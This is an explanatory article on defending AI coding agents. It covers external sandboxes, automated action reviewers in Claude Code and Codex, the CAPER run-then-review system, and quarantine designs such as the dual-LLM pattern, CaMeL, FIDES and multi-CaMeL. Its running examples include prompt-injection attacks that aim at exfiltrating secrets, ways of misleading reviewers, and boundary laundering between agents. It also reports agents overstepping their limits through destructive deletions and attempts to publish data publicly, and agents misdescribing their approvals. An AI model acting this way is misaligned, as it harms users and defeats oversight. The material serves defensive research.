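In November 2026 Willison released three prototypes of what he calls external sandboxes, built with Prime Radiant, an AI research lab. The agent runs on the user's computer as usual. To execute a command, it sends the command to a separate sandbox server on the same machine, which runs it in a small Linux system and returns the result.

The Linux system has only two connections to anything outside it. It can access folders the user has chosen to share, either read-only or writable, and it can use a proxy to reach sites the user allows. The proxy can add keys to requests without exposing them to the commands or the agent. Without the proxy, the sandbox has no network access.

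The three prototypes create the Linux system in different ways. One emulates a computer inside Node.js, a program for running JavaScript; another uses Apple's container software; and the third uses Microsoft's Quicksand with the emulator QEMU. All three accept commands in the same format, so the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi can work with any of them. A user could therefore change agents and keep the same boundary.

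Willison also considered running the agent inside the sandbox, as some hosted services do. He kept the agent outside so that it can't modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and so that the boundary is easier to audit. For unattended work, Anthropic advises putting the agent inside, because the sandbox doesn't restrict tools that run beside the agent on the host. Willison's demonstration with Pi avoids this problem by switching off the agent's built-in tools, so that it reads and writes files through the sandbox too.

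His main motive is to make smaller and cheaper models safer to use, including ones that run on the user's own computer. He considers them more prone to mistakes and easier to mislead with injected instructions. The automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex seem to him to work well, but they are part of those products, whereas an external sandbox protects the user of any model. So far the prototypes show that the arrangement works with three agents, but nobody has published measurements of how well the prototypes resist attack.

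### What a working boundary still lets through

Anthropic states that, however strong the isolation is, an agent that can write to the project can still alter its code, and any permitted network route can be used to send out data the agent can read.

The first limit is that the sandbox has to allow a repair that also weakens a security check. The harm comes later, when the maintainer publishes the code or runs it outside the sandbox. If the agent only needs to examine the code, the maintainer can share the project read-only. For a repair, Anthropic suggests an overlay, which collects the agent's changes in a separate layer that a person can inspect, apply or discard. This brings back human judgement, but the person makes one decision about the finished work instead of many along the way.

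The network limit lets a program reach any part of an approved site. GitHub, for example, hosts projects for millions of people, so permission to contact it covers a stranger's account as well as the maintainer's. After data left Claude Cowork through an approved address, Anthropic began to think of each entry on the list as permission to use all of the site's functions. Anthropic's standard proxy also relies on the site name that the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise where its data is going. For stronger guarantees, Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

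The more sites a sandbox allows, the more ways data might get out. Willison, in *Claude Code for web*, was "a little bit nervous" about the dozens of sites that the hosted service allowed by default, in case one of them offered an unintended way out. The default list now has more than a hundred entries, including several large cloud platforms that many unrelated customers share. Users can replace it with a shorter list or turn off general network access. Even then, a session can reach GitHub through the git proxy, as well as any connected services the user has enabled, because the list doesn't apply to that traffic. The files the agent reads go to the company that runs the model, with or without a sandbox.

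## The case for an automated reviewer in place of routine prompts

A sandbox that allows connections to GitHub can't distinguish uploading the repair from publishing a private file in a stranger's project. The maintainer could tell the difference, but would have to answer a prompt before every upload, on top of the day's other prompts. Supporters of automated review would have a separate model settle routine cases and send the maintainer only the few that need a person.

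An automated reviewer may leave very few requests for people to answer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval to go beyond it. The automated reviewer allowed 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, people would have faced 720 prompts instead of three requests for help. The ratio depends on the sandbox's settings and the kind of work.

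Many users respond to frequent prompts by getting rid of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of Codex users had a rule that allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost any program an agent might write. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, most often in sessions with full access, no sandbox and no automated review. This doesn't prove that a reviewer would have stopped the deletions, but it suggests that without automated review there is often no review at all.

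Trębacz and colleagues object to letting the agent judge its own actions. They argue that its developers optimise it to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, and its developers can test and improve it independently of the agent. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, has also launched a reviewer of this kind.

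### Which actions auto mode reviews

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a middle path between approving every change by hand and skipping permission checks altogether. The automated reviewer doesn't check everything. For each action, Claude Code works through a fixed order and stops at the first step that applies:

1. The user's own deny, ask and allow rules come first.
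2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the working folder, normally run without review.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including other shell commands, requests for web pages, calls to outside tools and file changes elsewhere on the computer.

Edits in the project skip the reviewer because the maintainer can inspect them through version control and checking each one would slow ordinary coding. The agent could therefore weaken a security check by editing a file, without review when it makes the edit. Anthropic's default rules block disabling a test that guards security behaviour, but they apply only to changes that reach the reviewer, such as one made through a shell command.

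Auto mode also suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any shell command or any Python script. People write these rules to avoid prompts, but in auto mode they would let the most dangerous commands run without review. Claude Code restores the rules when the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules, such as permission to run the project's tests, still apply, and Anthropic warns that even these can allow a command with a destructive argument. Users can prevent most of these cases with a setting that suspends every allow rule for shell commands.

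By default, the reviewer doesn't decide whether to run commands that delete critical folders, such as the user's home folder. Allow rules can't approve these commands. In a terminal, Claude Code asks the user and refuses the deletion if nobody responds within two minutes, so an unattended session can carry on with other work. Anthropic notes that Claude Code can fail to recognise some of these commands, and doesn't treat the check as a replacement for a sandbox.

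### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer is a language model, Claude Sonnet 5 by default. It receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions for the agent. Claude Code leaves out the agent's prose and tool output, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why.

An agent trying to finish a job could mislead the reviewer by writing that the user had already implicitly approved a step, or that a branch is certainly its own. Anthropic therefore wants the reviewer to judge the agent's actions and ignore its descriptions of them.

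A stranger's instructions usually reach the agent through tool output. In the running example, the reviewer never receives the issue, but it can still block a command that sends the settings file to an outside address, because that command doesn't fit the request to fix a crash. The agent does read the issue, so Anthropic adds a separate probe that screens incoming text and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

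The drawback of this design is that the reviewer lacks context. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent names a job number, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepted this drawback partly because of its own tests, in which the reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions when it also received the agent's prose and the tool output. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

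Anthropic documents this selection for the reviews that Claude Code requests itself, though in many sessions Anthropic's servers now carry out the review. Newer versions also give the reviewer a few facts that don't depend on the agent's account. For example, Claude Code checks for unfinished work before a command that could discard it, and gives the reviewer the result.

Delegated work needs extra checks. Claude Code can hand part of a task to a subagent, a second agent that works only on that part. The first agent's instructions appear where the user's message would normally go, so a reviewer that read only the subagent's conversation would mistake them for the user's. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, then each of the subagent's actions, then the finished work. If the last check raises a concern, the first agent still gets the results, with a warning attached.

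### How auto mode decides

The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning first, and is told to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model is given the same material and asked to reason carefully, and its second answer decides. Since only the final instruction changes, the system can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

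Under its rules, the reviewer must judge what an action would do in practice, whatever its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer has to consider the script's contents, which appear in the earlier tool call. The reviewer must also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it deleted branches on the shared server that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

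By default, auto mode trusts the working folder and the online copies of the project that the user configured before the session began. It treats every other destination as external until someone adds it to the settings. A project's own settings files can't add trusted destinations, so a stranger can't use them to get an address trusted.

A user can clear most blocks with a sufficiently specific message. The one built-in exception is data exfiltration, meaning sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The reviewer should never approve this, even at the user's explicit request, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. In principle, the exception covers the case from Anthropic's internal exercise, where the malicious request arrived as the employee's own message. Organisations can add their own absolute rules, but Anthropic warns that a custom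 list replaces the built-in rule unless it explicitly keeps the defaults.

The session normally continues after a block. The agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule it broke, and an instruction to look for a safer method instead of trying to get around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

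After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Repeated blocks may mean that the agent is trying to do something harmful, or that the reviewer lacks a fact about the user's systems, and a person can usually tell which. If the user approves the blocked action, auto mode resumes. An automated job may have nobody to ask. The original version ended such a job at the limit, but in current versions the agent skips the blocked action and continues with the rest.

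### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review covers fewer actions. When Codex asks to go beyond the sandbox, a second Codex agent reviews the request instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as a change of reviewer that grants no new permissions. The feature applies to commands that need to leave the sandbox, blocked network requests, file edits outside the permitted folders, visits to new websites, and outside tools that require approval. By default, these requests still go to the user, who can turn on Auto-review in the settings.

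The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their output, and the exact action that needs approval. It can also look up missing information without changing anything, though it rarely does. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, it can therefore check whether a job number came from a real search. But it also reads the agent's own account of its work and text that a stranger may have written. The two companies haven't tested their reviewers on the same set of overeager actions, so we can't tell from their published figures which choice is better.

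When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex receives the reason and must find a substantially safer approach or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews, end the current turn. The user can then approve a single retry of one exact action, but the reviewer also checks that retry and may refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer in April 2026, when it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It allowed 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that OpenAI staff had approved, a false-block rate of 0.9 percent if those approvals were right. It refused 90.3 percent of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour and 99.3 percent of synthetic prompt-injection cases that involved running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The prompt-injection figure fell to 90.2 percent when destructive deletion and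 data tampering were included, although the researchers often agreed that the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases behind any of these percentages.

OpenAI's human and automated testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect this kind of system to give firm guarantees. The reviewer's narrower scope also means that some harmful actions are never reviewed. In the running example, sending the settings file away would trigger a review, but a harmful edit to the project's code wouldn't, because it stays inside the sandbox. If the reviewer receives too many harmless requests, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox first. Teaching the reviewer to approve such requests would also make it worse at stopping dangerous ones.

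### What Anthropic's error rates measure

An automated reviewer can fail by blocking harmless work or by allowing harmful actions. Anthropic measured both kinds of failure on three sets of actions when auto mode was new.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
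| Real overeager actions | 52 | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false blocks, but it more than doubles the misses on both harmful sets. After each remaining false block, the agent usually needs one more attempt.

The 17 percent miss rate matters most for ordinary use, because real agents produced those actions while trying to help. It amounts to about nine misses in 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent, even if the sample were representative. It probably isn't, because Anthropic drew it from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, which leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

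In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the branch's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A person has the biggest advantage over the reviewer in judging consent, because that part of the decision depends most on knowing what the user meant.

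Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off the prompts, and arguably a step backwards for those who check every action carefully. Its later experiment suggests that few people check that carefully. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. The reviewer's model and instructions have changed since these measurements, so current rates may differ.

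Some of the changes followed a two-week test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that had succeeded. Anthropic then gave the reviewer clearer rules about handling data and more context, including whether a project is public and whether it holds uncommitted work. Apollo repeated the test with a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

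The result on the second set is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. The 7 percent figure is less informative, partly because it includes those attacks. If the unseen set also started at 12 percent, the two changes would have left it at nearly 8 percent.

Neither number measures the miss rate for ordinary traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weak points, and Anthropic considers them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Ordinary mistakes may be easier to catch because nobody has disguised them, or harder because they look like sensible steps in the task, as the overeager actions did. The chance that a session ends in harm also depends on how often the agent attempts something harmful, which Apollo's test didn't measure.

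### Letting the command run first

Auto mode and Auto-review both decide before a command runs, so their reviewers have to work out what it will do, and the command itself doesn't always show this. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the standard command, "make clean" followed by "make". The program make looks up what "clean" means in a project file called the Makefile.

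The user's request and the agent's command are identical in two workspaces, but the Makefiles differ. One deletes only the build folder, which the next step recreates, while the other deletes the source code folder and the project's entire version history. A reviewer that reads only the request and the command has to give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. A more capable model wouldn't help, because nothing in its input distinguishes the cases.

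Wu and colleagues' alternative, published in October 2026, is called CAPER. It runs the command before deciding whether to keep the result:

1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the container where the agent is working.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off and records what happens. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of lasting changes to files, attempted connections, output, and reads of protected files such as stored passwords. For small text files, the report shows which lines changed.
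4. A separate model compares the report with the user's task and allows or blocks the command.
5. If it allows the command, CAPER keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. If it blocks the command, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The report would show changes to build files in the harmless workspace, and deleted source code and version history in the destructive one. Those deletions go far beyond a request to rebuild, so the reviewer would have grounds to block the command, and CAPER would restore the files. An approved command runs only once, because the trial run becomes the real one. On typical tasks, the sandbox steps add about half a second to an approved command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one.

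### CAPER's results

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two benchmarks. One, SABER, is an existing set of tasks in which a legitimate request can lead to a specific harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. They used the 682 SABER tasks that need only shell commands. Some contain planted instructions, some invite the agent to make a mistake, and in others the state of the project makes the user's own request dangerous.

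The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, is built from an earlier set of tasks. It has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the job but also damages an unrelated file. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Blocking the tool in a safe twin is by definition a mistake, so a reviewer can't score well by blocking on suspicion alone.

CAPER had fewer harmful outcomes than all six existing systems compared. On SABER, 6.7 percent of tasks ended in harm with CAPER, against 14.8 to 21.2 percent with the others. On YoloFS-Ext, 7.8 percent did, against 35.3 to 94.1 percent, and CAPER blocked the tool in only one of the safe twins (1.0 percent). The table gives some of the individual results.

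| | SABER: harmful outcomes | YoloFS-Ext: harmful outcomes | YoloFS-Ext: safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as reviewer | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

For the auto mode row, Wu and colleagues ran the official Claude Code program with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer instead of an Anthropic model, and with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. The product that Anthropic ships, with Anthropic's own choice of models, might do better or worse. The comparison inside Claude Code is more useful because both systems used the same agent and the same reviewer model. Replacing auto mode's review with CAPER cut harmful outcomes by about a third on SABER and by almost nine tenths on YoloFS-Ext.

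Another test separates the value of the report from the quality of the reviewer. Without the report, CAPER's reviewer allowed harm in 17.6 percent of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks and blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins. When a model read the tool's files and predicted the effects, harm fell to 3.9 percent, but false blocks stayed at 61.8 percent. Only the observed effects reduced both harm and false blocks. Without this evidence, a cautious reviewer can prevent a lot of harm, but only by blocking most of the harmless work too.

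Observing the effects of a command doesn't help much if the agent has to judge them itself. YoloFS, another system in the comparison, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it undo them. In 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those tasks ended in harm.

Both benchmarks consist largely of situations designed to go wrong, so they provide little evidence of how CAPER would behave in ordinary use. On SABER, CAPER blocked at least one command in 78.8 percent of tasks. The agent safely completed 48.6 percent of tasks with CAPER, compared with 57.4 percent without review. Some of the tasks it no longer completed ended in appropriate refusals. The 1.0 percent figure comes from small test projects with one tool each, and a real build with hundreds of changed files would be harder to summarise and judge.

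### What CAPER can't undo

Restoring a snapshot reverses only the changes inside the container. If a command sends a password to an outside server or deletes a cloud database, the harm is done before the reviewer reads the report, so CAPER switches off the network during the trial. In one SABER task, a supposed dependency-checking script read a credentials file and tried to contact an outside address. The connection failed, the report recorded both steps, and the reviewer blocked the script.

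But some legitimate commands, such as uploading the repair to GitHub, need a working connection, so the maintainer can't find out what they do by running them in a closed container. Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder. The reviewer could then examine what the command tried to send, but not how the real service would respond.

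CAPER also reviews only shell commands and, like auto mode, leaves direct file edits to the harness. The effect of a harmful edit to the project's code may appear in a later report, when a command runs that code. But each report covers a single run, so it may miss damage that depends on the date or on something outside the container. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows how CAPER works and tries to defeat it, and Wu and colleagues leave that test for future work.

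## The case for keeping untrusted text away from the component that acts

CAPER judges a command by what it did, and the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex judge what the agent proposes to do. By then, a stranger's text may already have determined the action, and safety depends on the check catching it. People who favour quarantine want to intervene earlier, so that text from a public issue can't influence which actions the agent takes.

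Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that trained models and filters usually work but give no firm assurance, and that the permission prompts developers add behind them lead to fatigue. For banks, hospitals and large companies, they want rules that ordinary software enforces the same way every time. Other methods with the same aim give much weaker guarantees, such as labels that nothing forces the model to follow.

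### Marking text and ranking its sources

The oldest methods leave everything in one prompt and try to make the model treat some parts differently. Spotlighting, published in March 2024, marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from. The instruction hierarchy, published a month later, trains the model to prefer instructions from higher-ranking sources. StruQ separates the instruction from the data in the input and trains the model to ignore any instructions in the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can often add such methods to an existing agent.

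*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that marking untrusted text does not by itself make a system secure. For any marking, there is a possible model that follows instructions in the marked text anyway. Marking is secure only if the model does not follow those instructions, which nobody can guarantee. The paper also cites tests in which attackers got past twelve defences, including spotlighting, by adapting to each one.

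Current products still use ranking, for example in the roles that Codex gives to the items in its prompt. Training has also made attacks much less likely to work. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The second figure matters more to a public project, where a stranger can keep filing issues.

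### Screening what the tools bring back

Screening puts a separate check between the tool and the agent. In Claude Code, a proxy can use a small, fast model to inspect a tool's result before it enters the prompt. Anthropic recommends checking the results of any networked tool as strictly as web pages, because a safe tool can still deliver hostile text. A GitHub connector, for instance, may pass every malware check and then load a project description containing malicious instructions. Screening adds a delay, which Anthropic accepts because an attack may be impossible to detect afterwards. Once the text has steered the agent into sending data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

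The probe in Claude Code's auto mode warns the agent without changing the text, so any steps for reproducing a crash stay intact. But the agent that has read the hostile request still decides what to do about it. A filter that rewrites the text avoids this problem only if its output never works as an instruction, and Dongol points out that somebody has to show that it never does.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, object to inspecting content for attacks because attackers find new ways to evade each detector. They prefer to classify text by its source, so a public issue is untrusted whatever it contains and the defence does not depend on recognising an attack.

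### Two models with a controller between them

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the assistant into two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and calls tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes it could turn hostile at any moment. A controller, ordinary software like the harness, passes values between them.

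Willison's example is a request to summarise the user's latest email:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches it, stores it as a variable and tells the privileged model only the variable's name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of whatever that variable holds.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as a second variable and reports that the summary is ready.
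5. The privileged model asks to display the second variable, and the controller fills in the text for the user.

The privileged model never receives the email. It never receives the summary either, because a hostile email could make the quarantined model repeat the attack in its output. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it on.

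Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model makes that extra work useless. The pattern also treats whatever the user types or pastes in as trusted.

### CaMeL's plan comes before the reading

Researchers at Google DeepMind found that hostile text can still change the details of an action that the privileged model has planned correctly, and they built a system called CaMeL to prevent this. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document. But the quarantined model does the looking up, and hostile text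 in the notes can make it return an attacker's address. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

In CaMeL, the privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program calls tools, and calls the quarantined model to extract information from text. A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For example, if a message to Bob uses an address taken from untrusted notes, a policy might allow it only if the user already trusts that address, and otherwise require the user's approval.

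Since the program exists before any model opens the notes, nothing in them can add a step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent keeps to a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. The notes may still affect which of the plan's existing branches runs.

Keeping untrusted text away from the privileged model means that the model has to write code for data it hasn't seen. It needs an exact description of what each tool returns, and it can't add a step when a result shows that one is missing. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most failures on harmless tasks to writing the code before seeing the data. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about leaving it to ordinary users.

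### How FIDES decides where a value may go

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses each action after the last result, but uses labels to control the loop. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a later paper on the same approach, counts both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of Willison's pattern.

Each piece of data has two labels. Its integrity is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and its confidentiality is public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. Combining a trusted secret with untrusted public text gives an untrusted secret, or (T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H) in Costa and colleagues' notation. A finer version replaces "public" and "secret" with a list of permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B,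 C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text made from both.

The harness then enforces two basic rules before a tool call:

- A consequential action may run only if the choice of tool and all the details supplied to it are trusted.
- Data may go to a destination only if everyone who can read that destination may read the data.

The first rule stops untrusted text from causing an action, but it would make an ordinary agent nearly useless, because once the model reads one untrusted document, its whole conversation becomes untrusted, and so does every tool call it makes afterwards. The second rule doesn't stop the text from causing an action, but it limits what the action can reveal.

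FIDES therefore hides a result in a variable whenever reading it would make the conversation's label more restrictive, and the model can read everything else. A policy can also set different rules for different parts of an action, such as requiring a message to have a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted content in it.

Sometimes the privileged model needs information from the hidden text to choose its next step. It can then query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but a yes or no carries at most one bit of information, and a policy may allow that much influence. Costa and colleagues left this option out of the version they tested.

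FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted attacks. Excluding misjudged cases, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with the rules switched off. With the rules on, no attack succeeded against either agent. The rules therefore provided the security, while the hidden variables mostly helped the agent finish its work under them. Under the rules, FIDES completed 59 percent of the office tasks, compared with 37 percent for the ordinary agent. In the travel tasks, where the rules seldom interfered, FIDES completed 41 percent and the ordinary agent 73 percent. These results come from GPT-4o, now an old model. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, handled the variables better.

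### One value from the public issue

Suppose the maintainer asks an agent like FIDES to send a colleague a summary of the crash in the public issue. The harness fetches the issue, labels it untrusted and public, and stores it as a variable. The privileged model calls the quarantined model for a two-sentence description of the crash. That model reads the whole issue, including the stranger's extra request, and writes the description. The harness stores the description as a second variable, also labeled untrusted and public.

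The privileged model then issues a call to send the second variable to the colleague. The decision to send a message and the recipient both came from the maintainer's request, so they are trusted. The content is untrusted, but the policy allows untrusted content in messages, and the colleague may read it because it is public. The harness therefore sends the message.

| Value | Where it came from | Labels | What the policy allows |
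|---|---|---|---|
| The colleague's address | The maintainer's request | Trusted, public | Use as a recipient |
| The text of the issue | A stranger | Untrusted, public | Reading by the quarantined model |
| The description of the crash | The quarantined model, from the issue | Untrusted, public | Use as the content of a message |
| A contact address in the issue | The quarantined model, from the issue | Untrusted, public | No use as a recipient |
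| The settings file with the key | The project | Trusted, secret | Sending only to people who may read it |

The stranger's request to send out the settings file does not affect the agent's actions, because the only model that reads it has no tools, and the model with tools receives a variable name instead of the text. At worst, the quarantined model copies the request into the description, and the colleague receives a strange message.

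The repair is harder to fit into this scheme because the privileged model needs information about the crash to choose a file to edit. If it reads the description, its conversation becomes untrusted, and the first rule blocks any edit that counts as consequential. It could instead be told only which of the project's 16 modules contains the fault. The stranger would then control at most four bits, and could send the agent to the wrong module but not give it a new task.

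### What the stranger can still influence

Control-flow integrity protects the user only as far as the plan limits what the agent can do. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL and an agent of their own on 144 pairings of 16 AgentDojo banking tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of these, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so a plan written in advance should block it without any labels. With its policy checks off, CaMeL still failed twice in this group. The user had asked it to follow the instructions in a file, and the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each kind of instruction, so text in the file could trigger any of the tools. A maintainer who tells an agent to follow whatever instructions are in an issue risks the same result.

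A manipulated answer can also corrupt an action that belongs in the plan. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. In the banking tests, attacks on the agent built by Garby and colleagues succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the bill. Labels that record where the bill came from can't establish whether the user owes the money.

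The agent could pay only because its plan had endorsed the file's contents, which means relabelling them as trusted. Without endorsement, the harness blocks both the false bill and the genuine one. Removing endorsement cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 75 to 62.5 percent with one model, and from about 65 to 54 percent with another. CaMeL completed 37.5 percent with its policies on, roughly half its share with them off. These percentages are rough because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times.

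Secrets can leak even when whoever wrote the untrusted text can't choose the agent's action. Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it has no leak that the reference agent lacks. An assistant meant to share its owner's calendar with anyone who requests a meeting can pass this test even if a planted instruction makes it share the calendar, but it fails if the instruction also makes it send a password-reset code.

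Dongol proved three results about quarantine by this standard:

- Without tags, the dual-LLM pattern leaks. The quarantined model can copy the user's private notes into an answer, and the plan may then send that answer out.
- With tags in the style of CaMeL, the agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves, as long as outsiders can't see the requests it refuses. But it also refuses to send the honest reply.
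- If the plan branches on the quarantined model's answer, the agent leaks despite the tags. In Dongol's example, it sends an outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both values are public and pass the check, but the choice between them can reveal something about the notes.

The third result applies to CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode, which should close this channel by tagging values with the conditions that led to them, but Dongol left that mode for future work. FIDES doesn't track this kind of influence either. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that secrets don't flow directly into an outgoing action, because a stricter rule would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read a secret.

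A blunter rule needs no second model. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the harness permanently withdraws every tool an attack could use. Dongol proved that this makes an agent with a fixed plan relatively secure, assuming that each attack triggers single calls and that the attacker can't watch their timing. A maintainer could apply the rule by cutting off uploads and network access before the agent opens the issue, but the agent then couldn't publish its fix. Dongol's results also don't cover agents that choose every call as they go, which is how Claude Code and Codex normally work.

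Software that tracks labels can have faults. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter updates a label only on the branch the program takes, so a value can depend on a secret and still be labelled public. CaMeL also retries failed programs in an outer loop that it doesn't track, and repeated attempts can reveal more than a single run would. Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language for writing agents. They gave a computer-checked proof that a result in LLMbda can depend only on inputs that its label permits, although whether a program finishes may still reveal something. Endorsement must appear explicitly in the program, where a reviewer can find it, and it can't weaken the protection of secrets.

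### Hand-offs between agents

Labels also have to carry over when one agent gives work to another. In October 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues showed what happens when they don't, using a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent took the user's request, a second agent read a database and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted a request in the database to send the data to an outside address.

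The first two agents correctly stored the database text as a variable, and their privileged models never read it. But the coordinating agent's program inserted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that instruction as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted request as a trusted order and added an email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They showed that in any system where agents may pass untrusted results to one another as instructions, protecting each agent separately can't rule it out.

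The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each hand-off between agents two channels. One carries the instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other channel carries values that the privileged model can't see, with their tags attached. The researchers compared the designs on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each combination of model and design.

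| Share of attacks that succeeded | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
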